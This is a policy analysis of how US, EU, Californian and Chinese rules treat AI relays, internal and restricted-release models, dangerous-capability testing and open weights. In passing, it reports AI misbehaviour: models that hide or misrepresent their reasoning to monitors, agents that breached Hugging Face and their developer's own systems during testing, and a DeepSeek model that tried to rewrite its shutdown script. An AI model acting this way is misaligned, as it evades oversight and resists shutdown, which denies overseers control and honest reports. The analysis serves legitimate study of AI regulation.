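| Cloud provider | Who rents machines, and for how much computing | A dangerous conversation that uses very little computing |
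| App maker | Suspicious accounts among its own users | Patterns across other apps; the meaning of technical requests |
| Developer, using codes from the app maker | Repeated misuse by one user | People with several accounts; intermediaries that send false codes |

Developers can investigate a business before signing a contract with it, which works well for a small number of customers but badly for the general public. In June, Anthropic found that it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time. Even when developers know who a customer is, they still have to decide whether the customer is acceptable. OpenAI and Google knew they were selling to Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and the sales were lawful.

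*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) is the best-known case for putting duties on cloud companies. It proposes that firms renting out computing power for frontier AI should secure their systems and keep records. They should also verify each customer's identity, type of work (such as training or running a model) and amount of computation. A provider can estimate the last two largely from information it already has, without reading the customer's data.

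This proposal suits large training runs, and the American chip rule of November 2026 follows a similar logic when it makes suppliers consider who will rent a data centre's computing power. The proposal works much less well against misuse of a finished model, because three questions about pumps use very little computation and are the same type of work as everyone else's questions.

Cloud duties would also have to reach small hosts to affect relays. Team Cymru found its first 10,867 relays on 457 networks, and no single provider hosted more than about 11 percent of the relays. A duty on the five largest hosts would therefore cover at most about 55 percent of the relays, and those could move to other hosts.

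App makers know their users best, but many would struggle to review the flags. In the water-pump example, the classifier produces 200 false flags a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly 17 hours, the work of about two full-time employees, for an app with 300 customers. Someone would also have to know which questions about pumps are normal. A large developer can spread the cost of this expertise over thousands of apps.

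The fourth arrangement divides the work more sensibly. The app maker keeps each user's name and sends the developer a stable code instead. OpenAI's API has an optional field for this code in each request. The developer looks for patterns and can block one code without suspending the app. For the three fronts, the developer would send the app maker the three codes and ask whether the accounts were connected. The app maker would check the payment details and reply that one card pays for all three.

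This depends on the app maker being honest. A relay can send a new code with every request, or the same code for everyone, and the developer may not notice. Codes therefore make lawful intermediaries easier to supervise but do very little about unlawful ones. Developers have to find those by other means, such as the relay addresses that Team Cymru shared with them.

### Privacy, small firms and displacement

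A stable code lets a developer follow one person's questions for months, even without a name, and people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces. Some people use Duck.ai because it prevents developers from doing this. The agencies' complaint about aggregators that hide user information could apply equally to a privacy service with honest customers. A law requiring codes for every model would end such services, and most of the people affected would never have asked anything dangerous.

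Every company that keeps users' requests is another place from which they can leak. In an extreme case, some Chinese relays sell complete records of users' programming sessions to model developers, according to a lawyer interviewed by China Newsweek. A lawful intermediary has more to lose by selling such records, but a rule that made each firm in a chain store the full text would still create more copies that could leak. It would be safer for the firm that runs the model to keep the text for a short period and for the other firms to keep only account records.

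Exempting small app makers would reduce their costs, but the three fronts could then choose a small app. It seems better to vary the duty with the model. Anthropic already limits Mythos 5 to organisations it has checked, and it could be reasonable to require an app maker that wants a model with strong cyber capabilities to identify its customers. For a model that mostly helps with homework, a code and a duty to answer the developer's questions would probably be enough. The developer would have to tell app makers which kind of model they are buying, but EU law doesn't require it to share the results of dangerous-capability tests with them.

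Stricter checks will also send some people elsewhere. Someone who fails an identity check can download an open model or pay a relay, though Zhang and colleagues' evidence suggests the relay may well cheat them. That risk is a real obstacle for a determined attacker, but regulators can't rely on it.

Ordinary users who leave the official channels make it harder for developers to detect attempts to copy their models. The American developers' access bans have put Chinese students and programmers on the same relays as any laboratory that wants to copy a model, and their requests arrive mixed together. If the students and programmers could buy access lawfully under their own names, the remaining relay traffic would be smaller and more suspicious. But according to Zhang and colleagues, the developers restrict access by region for legal and security reasons.

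## Models that are never offered to the public

A rule on public services does not apply to a model that its developer uses only internally or supplies only to organisations it has chosen (restricted release), because the public has no access to it. Developers have handled some of the most capable models of 2026 in one of these two ways.

### What the companies have held back

Developers already use models internally before launching them. Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026), a legal commentary, collects examples from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and tests. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, and the number of staff using it grew over time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that the best internal models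 in February and March 2026 were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which no other model had ever completed. Mythos completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, according to the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. Anthropic gave the model to 12 American technology companies and another 40 organisations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

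Mythos 5 followed in June alongside Fable 5, a public version with more safeguards. OpenAI planned a similar split in September. It would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In these cases the public gets the model but not its least restricted version. Because the Commission counts every version from the first large training run as one model, selling Fable 5 in Europe probably brings Mythos 5 under the model rules too.

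Anthropic also has a model, "Model 2", that it doesn't plan to release. It appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5, and staff use both heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic was less confident in its risk assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

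By November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. Mills (2026) reports this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some people in these debates favor reserving future frontier models for internal use, and others favor ending their training.

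Internal use has risks of its own. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which a public chatbot can't do. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, besides breaking into Hugging Face, breached OpenAI's own systems during testing, and that Meta reported a similar escape.

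### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper examined the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a Senate bill from September 2025. They found that all four could miss internal use, because the scope is unclear, the assessments are too static, or the regulator lacks information.

AIREA has the clearest scope problem. It would require developers of advanced models to give the Energy Department their code, training data and weights on request. But it bans only the deployment of non-compliant models, and it defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper read this to mean that a company could refuse the request without consequence as long as it kept the model to itself.

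The two state laws require a large developer's framework to explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It presumably covers a whole company relying on a coding agent for a year but not twenty engineers trying one out for a week, and most real cases lie somewhere between.

Static assessment is a problem because developers can change an internal model every day, with no customers who need a stable version. SB 53 lets each developer write its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. Suppose a developer sets the line at a 10 percent improvement on some test and compares each week's version with the previous week's. The model improves by 2 percent a week during the 13 weeks between its reports to the state:

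1.02¹³ ≈ 1.29

The model is now 29 percent better, but no weekly change has come close to the threshold. If the developer had compared each version with the last version it had assessed, the model would have crossed the threshold in week five. The EU's Code of Practice is somewhat better because it ties reassessment to events, such as giving a model new tools, though the developer still judges whether the change is material.

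Under New York's registration duty, large developers must file a statement with the Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years, so the state will know which companies to watch. The statement doesn't include which models a company uses internally or what they can do, and a power to demand documents is of limited use to an official who doesn't know that a model exists.

Kwon and Casper argue that a public release produces signals even if the developer doesn't cooperate, because users complain and researchers run tests, while internal use produces none. The events of 2026 partly contradict this. Outsiders learned about Model 2 from Anthropic's risk report and about the mood inside the companies from employees. They learned about the summer's accidents after models had reached other firms' systems. But a regulator can't rely on voluntary reports, leaks and accidents for this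 information.

Leaks also depend on legal protection. SB 53's whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer without those duties who notices something alarming may not qualify. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act.

They suggest basing duties on what a model does, for example whether the developer relies on it for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Such a test would track the danger well, but the regulator would have to rely on the developer's account. A threshold for the total computation spent running a model would be easier to verify, but it would also cover a harmless model that thousands of employees use to draft emails.

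### Does the AI Act cover internal use?

The AI Act doesn't expressly settle whether it covers internal use. Pistillo calls this an open question but thinks the Act can reasonably be read to cover most internal use.

His argument is stronger for AI systems than for the models inside them. The Act applies to a provider that puts a system into service in the Union, and its definition of putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use". If an American developer gives a coding agent to the staff of its Dublin office, it has arguably put the agent into service. The staff's use of the agent may also make the company a "deployer", which the Act defines as anyone using a system under their authority. Even if only staff in California use the agent, the Act may apply when they send its output to Dublin, because the Act covers systems whose output is used in the Union.

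The duties on dangerous capabilities, however, belong to the Act's rules on models, which apply only when a provider places a model on the market. A broad reading of "market" could extend these rules to models that are never offered to the public. The supply must take place in the course of a commercial activity, which the Commission's guide to product law describes as supply in a business-related context, and an EU regulation on deforestation includes goods that a trader uses in its own business. By analogy, a developer could place a model on the market by using it in its own business. Pistillo doubts this reading because it strains the ordinary meaning of the words and nearly erases the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

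He finds Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, more persuasive. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools to edit code or run experiments, so nearly every useful internal model is part of a system. If giving that system to staff puts it into service, the model counts as on the market and the Act's duties for models apply.

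However, the same recital exempts a developer from the model duties when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise treats internal use as market entry only if the process is essential or affects people's rights, so whether the duties apply depends largely on what counts as "essential".

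By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to TNW's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. If a model writes and maintains most of the software behind a commercial API, it seems essential to that service. Anthropic could reply that no particular model is essential, since its engineers could go back to Mythos 5 if they lost Model 2. But almost any model can be replaced in that way, so the Commission's example would cover very little under this reading.

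The exemption applies much more plausibly to the unreleased research version of Claude that an Anthropic mathematician used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because no customer's service depended on the proof. A model that only helps to design its successor is harder to classify, because it is essential to a service that doesn't exist yet.

Recital 97 may also carry limited weight, because EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but don't let a recital override one. A developer could therefore challenge the sentence that treats its internal model as placed on the market, and the Commission could challenge a broad reading of the sentence that exempts it.

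### The research exemptions

Two provisions of the Act exempt research. One of them, Article 2(8), applies only until a system is placed on the market or put into service, so it doesn't settle whether the Act covers internal use. If giving a coding agent to staff counts as putting it into service, the exemption ends that day; otherwise, it may last until the first sale.

Article 2(6) excludes models and systems built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Model 2 would probably not qualify, because Anthropic's staff use it for ordinary coding and other work. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once the system is in service.

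Pistillo borrows the boundary of scientific research from EU chemicals law, which limits such research to controlled conditions and less than one tonne of a substance a year. The AI equivalent might be training a small model to behave badly in order to study the result. Improving the training method for next year's commercial model would be product research.

The comparison works less well for scale, as he acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider, for example, is a large scientific project. EU data protection law also sets no size limit on scientific research, and defines it to include technological development and privately funded work. A developer could use that broader definition to argue that much of its AI research is scientific, but it would still have to show that the model had no other purpose.

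### What the authorities receive

California avoids most of this argument because SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to send summaries of their risk assessments on internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Developers must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries are confidential, and the form for reporting a critical safety incident must record whether the incident involved internal use, according to the statute's text on the legal database Counsel Stack.

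The state gets only summaries, without the underlying test results, and cannot independently check them. The summaries cover only catastrophic risk, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If the developer thinks the likely damage is smaller, a summary might omit signs that a model often tries to escape its test environment.

China's Interim Measures require no such summary because they exempt internal use, however capable the model is. Unlike the European research exemption, this one does not depend on a scientific purpose. A Chinese developer could run its whole business on an unreleased model and remain outside the Measures, though other Chinese laws might still apply.

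| Rules | Do they cover a model used only by its developer? | What the authority receives |
|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | No | Nothing under the Measures |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Disputed | A high-level safety framework and reports of serious incidents, from companies that follow the Code |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the developer is large | Confidential summaries and incident reports |
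| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes, if the developer is large and the model has a link to New York | Registration, confidential summaries and incident reports |
| AIREA (bill) | In principle, but without enforcement | Code, data and weights, if the Energy Department knows to ask |

The European row is weaker than statements from Brussels suggest. In April, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Code obliged Anthropic to address risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026). But the Code is voluntary, and it does not require the detailed report on a model's capabilities and tests until the company places the model on the market. The Commission also describes the duty to notify as covering models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that never intends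 to sell a model might conclude that it has nothing to notify.

### A release to fifty companies

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It gives 50 companies access through an API so their security staff can look for weaknesses in their own networks. Forty of the companies are in the United States, nine are in China and one is a shipping firm in Rotterdam. This example leaves out export controls.

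The Chinese Measures probably require no filing, because the nine Chinese companies use the model internally and a fixed list of contract partners doesn't seem to count as the public. The same would be true for 500 companies, but a filing could be required if one of the nine put the model into a product for its own customers.

In the EU, the Rotterdam contract is enough for the AI rules to apply, and calling it a free preview wouldn't by itself change that. The model is far above the threshold for systemic risk, so the developer must also meet the testing and security duties.

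In California, any one of the 50 contracts counts as deployment, so the developer must publish its transparency report by the time the first company gets access, as Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53 creating new requirements for developers* explains.

| Change to the example | Chinese filing | EU model duties | Californian public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Rotterdam firm removed | Probably not | Not because of these contracts | Yes |
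| Training took 9 × 10²⁵ operations | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Developer keeps the model in-house | No | Disputed | No, only confidential summaries |

The case in the second row weakens an advantage of the European design, because this developer would lose only one contract by giving up all its European customers. If it did, European defenders would lose access to the tool, while an attacker could still use the model's findings against them.

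Mythos Preview came close to this example. When Anthropic gave the model to chosen partners in April, the company's cyber models weren't yet available in the EU, according to Reuters. CMS was unsure whether the Act would apply if someone used a model blocked in Europe to hack European software, and thought Anthropic could probably rely on the research exemption if necessary. Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

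Before that, access came by agreement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Anthropic's programme. By September ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, but neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said which version of Mythos the agency had. This matters because tests of a version with strong safeguards may reveal little about what the partners' version can do.

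### Do release duties encourage secrecy?

Kwon and Casper warn that if oversight focuses on release, the most capable systems may stay inside companies, where oversight is least developed. The law would be the cause only if it led a developer to withhold a model it would otherwise have released.

Companies give different reasons. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because of what hackers could do with it. It told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release. Neither explanation mentions legal duties, but a company avoiding them would be unlikely to say so. Calling a model dangerous can also make its developer look good, and CMS notes that sceptics dismiss such warnings as publicity.

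Developers may also withhold a model for commercial reasons. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), suggests in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 may be highly specialised for internal tasks, or that Anthropic may worry about accelerating others. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Even without regulation, a company with a better automated researcher than its rivals may gain more by using it than by selling it.

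The burden of the duties also makes them an unlikely reason for withholding a model from the public. In California, a developer that releases a model mainly has to publish a report as well, and the maximum penalty is small for a frontier developer. European duties are more demanding, but a developer can avoid them by not releasing the model there, so they might explain why a model is unavailable in Europe but not why it is also unavailable in the US.

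The timing doesn't fit well either. OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house for six months before any of these laws existed. METR's average of two months comes from early 2026, when the EU's model duties had already applied for half a year. Comparing one model with an average isn't fair, and the gap may have widened again since. But the employees who spoke to Mills attributed the latest delays to safety problems, and they feared that executives would put profits first and release models too early.

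There is thus little evidence that current release duties make companies hold models back, but these duties do affect what outsiders learn when a company holds a model back for other reasons. A Californian developer that sells a model to one bank must publish a summary of its risk assessment, but if it gives the model only to its own employees, even thousands of them, it sends the state a confidential summary.

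Stricter release rules could make the warning more accurate. A developer that had to wait months for approval, as it might under the MONITOR Act, could use the model internally in the meantime and might decide not to apply at all. The June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave developers another reason for caution. A company's own rules can have the same effect. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and during a longer wait the company may use a model internally with fewer safeguards.

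Kwon and Casper would apply the same security and safety requirements to comparable internal and external models, so a developer would gain no regulatory advantage by keeping a model in-house. The rule would need an exception for early experiments, because otherwise researchers would have to complete a full assessment before they could find out what they had built. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted the underlying point, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

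## Who must test for dangerous capabilities on each route

A law can apply to a powerful model without requiring anyone to find out whether it is dangerous. In China, for example, a company has to test its chatbot before opening it to the public, but a model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass the test.

### What a Chinese developer tests

The test comes from the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025 and supports filing and registration. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

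| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content against socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copying protected work, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health |
| Failures in sensitive services such as medicine | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers |

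A provider must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. When an evaluator samples the model's answers, at least 90 percent must be free of all these risks. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history.

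An evaluator could count help with hacking as content that endangers national security, so the test doesn't exclude the subject. But hacking carries little weight in the result. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 questions ask for help with cyberattacks, and the model helps expertly every time but answers everything else acceptably:

1,950 ÷ 2,000 = 97.5%

The model passes. The refusal questions might expose the problem, but they test only whether the model declines a request, not how much it could help a user who disguises an attack as routine maintenance.

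Providers following the standard must also check for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and guard against attacks on the model. These measures protect the model from hackers but don't test its ability to hack other systems.

Chinese officials know about the dangers that the standard leaves out. In September 2025 two bodies under the CAC published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which warns that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI, and that people could lose control of advanced systems. It suggests keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and building "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) stress that the framework isn't binding, but they expect China to turn such guidance into technical standards and rules much faster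 than the United States would. The standards for labelling AI-generated content developed this way.

### What the EU requires

The EU's Code of Practice names four systemic risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. A model that can carry out cyberattacks therefore falls within its subject matter.

Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them to find and reduce systemic risks. According to CSET, a company that follows the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI benefits from a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* says that a company that doesn't sign the Code has to explain to the AI Office how it will comply instead.

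Under the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), developers must evaluate a model throughout its life, so one test before launch isn't enough. They will often have to use state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. A multiple-choice quiz would be unlikely to rule out that a model is good at hacking. A simulated attack on a corporate network, like the one the UK's AI Security Institute used to test Mythos, would be much more informative.

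Companies that follow the Code must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before they place the model on the market. They must also report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, according to the law firm BCLP.

### What California and Washington examine

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

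- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as extortion, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition's clause on cyberattacks might not cover an attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step, even if it causes $2 billion in damage, because the developer could argue that a human was overseeing the model. Help with a biological weapon is covered whether or not a human is in charge.

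A large developer uses the test methods in its own framework, because SB 53 doesn't prescribe any test. The developer doesn't have to use outside evaluators, but when it publishes its summary of the results, it must disclose the extent of their involvement.

The incidents that developers must report are similarly narrow. They include harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control or theft of model weights that causes death or injury. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a criminal directed the model in an attack that cost a hospital $50 million but injured nobody, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it.

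The federal review examines hacking ability, which California defines narrowly. The National Security Agency (NSA) is developing the classified benchmark with the government's cybersecurity agency, the Treasury and the national standards institute. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, an opinion article in Just Security, argues that hacking suits such a benchmark because it is relatively objective whether a model has exploited a real vulnerability. Experts disagree much more about how to measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

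California's SB 53 and the federal review would be more useful together. SB 53 covers help with pathogens, which the federal benchmark does not cover, and the benchmark covers hacking under human direction, which SB 53 may not. But a developer can decline the federal review.

### One model on seven routes

Suppose a large developer has trained a model that can break into a well-defended corporate network. Training took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 15 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 1.5 times California's threshold. Assume also that each government has jurisdiction over the developer and the firms it supplies.

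Each cell below lists, in sequence, who must test the model, who must report an incident, and who can order the supply stopped. In China, the tests and reports mainly concern content.

| Route | China's Interim Measures | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | US federal measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Developer / developer / CAC | Developer / developer / Commission | Developer, by its own method / developer / nobody | NSA, if the developer agrees / nobody / Commerce |
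| Developer's API | Developer / developer / CAC, if open to the public | Developer / developer / Commission | Developer, by its own method / developer / nobody | NSA, if the developer agrees / nobody / Commerce |
| Cloud platform | Firm offering the service / same firm / CAC, if open to the public | Developer / developer / Commission | Developer, by its own method / developer / nobody | NSA, if the developer agrees / nobody / Commerce |
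| Another firm's app | Developer, with the app maker relying on its filing / both / CAC | Developer / developer / Commission | Developer, by its own method / developer / nobody | NSA, if the developer agrees / nobody / Commerce |
| Aggregator or reseller | Aggregator or reseller / same firm / CAC, if open to the public | Developer / developer / Commission | Developer, by its own method / developer / nobody | NSA, if the developer agrees / nobody / Commerce |
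| Open weights | Probably nobody / nobody / nobody | Developer / developer / Commission, except for copies already downloaded | Developer, by its own method / developer / nobody | NSA, if the developer agrees / nobody / perhaps Commerce, before publication |
| Internal use | Nobody / nobody / nobody | Disputed / disputed / disputed | Developer, by its own method / developer / nobody | Nobody / nobody / Commerce, for foreign staff |

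The Chinese column changes most from route to route, but for this model the differences matter less than they seem. A developer that moves from a public chatbot to private contracts avoids a content test that probably wouldn't have found the hacking ability. The move still affects oversight, because the CAC can shut down a public service but may not know about a private contract.

Under SB 53, California can fine a developer but can't order it to stop a launch, so the company decides whether to release its model. If a developer's own tests show that the model could disable a power grid, it can still release the model and comply with the Act, provided its framework allows release with extra monitoring and it publishes all this honestly. The report might still scare off customers, and other laws might apply if someone got hurt.

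By contrast, the Commerce Department has shown that it can remove a model from every hosted channel in an evening, although the legal basis was weak. But no developer has to give the federal government test results or report an incident to it. When the government acted on a jailbreak in June, it relied on research by another company, Amazon.

The EU column is the same for the first five routes because the developer remains responsible when other firms pass its model on. This works well for testing, which the developer can do before it supplies anyone. Reporting is harder because the developer must report serious incidents that it may not know about, such as a reseller's customer using the model to attack a hospital.

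### After the weights are public

Publishing a model's weights removes the means of supervision that the other external routes provide. Users run the model on their own machines, so the developer can't read their requests or close their accounts. If the developer finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't replace the old copies. Investigators may find malicious code on a victim's network without being able to tell which model wrote it. A hosting company could monitor customers who rent its machines, but none of the four designs clearly requires it to look for dangerous uses.

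Downloaded model weights also come without the filters that run on the developer's servers. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 percent of cases with the provider's filters on and 40 percent with them off, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A test of the hosted service would therefore have understated the rate for people who downloaded the weights by a factor of more than three.

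The EU requires the developer to test the model before publishing it. Open-source developers are normally exempt from some of the documentation duties, but the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that this exemption doesn't extend to models with systemic risk. The hypothetical model is far above the threshold for systemic risk, so its developer must evaluate it as thoroughly as a closed model. The Commission can order the developer to take the files down, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

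Under the EU's one-third rule, a firm that later removes the model's refusals must test for dangerous capabilities only if the removal takes more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If it takes 5 × 10²¹, one ten-thousandth of that limit, nobody has to test the altered version, though the original developer should have considered that someone might remove the refusals.

In California, publishing a model's weights counts as deployment because other people receive the model to use, copy and modify. The developer must publish its report by the time it publishes the weights. The US export rules, by contrast, exempt published software.

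### Is a downloadable file a public service in China?

In China, a developer that only publishes a model file probably does not have to file or register. The Chinese standard defines a generative AI service as one that generates content for the public, through a chat window, an API or similar means, and a file on a website generates nothing until somebody runs it. If a company downloads the file and uses it to run a public chatbot, that company has to file or register.

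The standard also covers models that run on users' own devices, and the CAC has accepted filings for such services from phone makers, so a model can be part of a public service even when it runs on a machine the user owns. But the standard expects providers of these services to activate them through official channels, send security updates and remind users to install new versions. These duties suit a phone maker, which has a continuing connection to its customers, but a developer that has published a model file can't perform them.

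In practice, the question often matters less for content than for hacking. Many developers of open models also run a public chatbot on the same model, so they must file it. The standard's 90 percent test applies to the model's answers before any filtering, so a model that passes should still avoid some unacceptable content after it is downloaded. No equivalent test measures what the model could do in a cyberattack.

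### The new export rules

China's Ministry of Commerce has started to regulate the transfer of models abroad. On October 16, 2026, it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Its *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) also requires exporters to register transfers of these technologies immediately, while the final list is pending.

The hypothetical model would be on the draft list as a large model because it meets one of the proposed criteria, training with more than 10²⁶ operations. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) gives the others as more than 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten ranking for capability, citing an account linked to the state broadcaster.

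The export draft covers copying such a model onto a foreign customer's machines, but not access through an API, a website or an app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The Chinese chatbot for users in Brazil, the earlier example, would therefore still need no permission, and neither would an API contract with a Brazilian company. The Interim Measures exempt both because the users are abroad, and the export draft exempts both because the users receive only answers. Washington's June directive, by contrast, treated access to answers as something the US government could control.

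The controls are unusually lenient towards open weights. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that companies could open-source AI technology under an automatic licence, granted almost as soon as they applied. Technology that is already public would be outside the controls.

However, the draft could either allow or prohibit the publication of a model that is good at cyberattacks. It would restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities, which could still qualify for the automatic licence, but prohibit the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code. One general-purpose model can do both. The developer could probably publish it at once if officials treated it as vulnerability-finding technology, but publication could be illegal if they treated it as malicious-code technology. The ministry's public explanation doesn't settle which category applies to a general-purpose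 model.

### DeepSeek's own rule

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of open models, published a policy on December 3, 2026, that goes well beyond the filing test. It covers the same four risks as the EU's Code. Hosting a model and publishing its weights need separate approvals, and DeepSeek must test a model without the service's filters before publishing it.

DeepSeek compares each model with its rivals separately for each kind of risk:

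| Tier | The model's ability in one risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open model, but below the leading closed ones | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Evidence of a safety margin below its "red lines", and committee approval |

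If the hypothetical model matched the best closed models at hacking, it would be L3 even if it knew little about biology. This is sensible because an average score could hide a single dangerous ability.

The tiers are relative, which is less reassuring. If a rival published a model that was slightly better at hacking, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 without becoming any safer. Publishing DeepSeek's model might then add little danger, because attackers would use the rival's instead. But if every developer relied on this argument, one careless release would lower the standard for all of them.

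DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, product and other teams, and it may invite outside experts. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed limits, and ChinaTechNews notes that the company hasn't committed to publishing its full safety analysis for the strongest models.

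### Can Beijing act without a written rule?

Gaps in Chinese law matter less if officials can stop a dangerous release anyway. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that Beijing could stop companies from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means".

Recent events support him. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup founded in China. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that officials from the same agency attended the trade ministry's closed meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai that summer. A company that needs official approval for its next product has a strong reason to follow advice given at such a meeting. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly interprets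 the October proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop the flow of open models, even though it isn't doing so now.

Informal pressure can be faster than a statute, and a company can't escape it through clever contract drafting. But it works only if officials know that a model is dangerous, and none of the binding Chinese rules described here clearly requires developers to test for that. The new export registration mainly covers the technology's sender, recipient, destination, purpose and cost. Officials also have to apply pressure early, because they can't retrieve a model file once thousands of people have copied it.

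Webster infers from the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials didn't consider their risks unacceptable. He may well be right, because a joint American and British analysis rated the leading Chinese models' offensive cyber capabilities as significantly behind. But the releases don't show whether any official examined the models.

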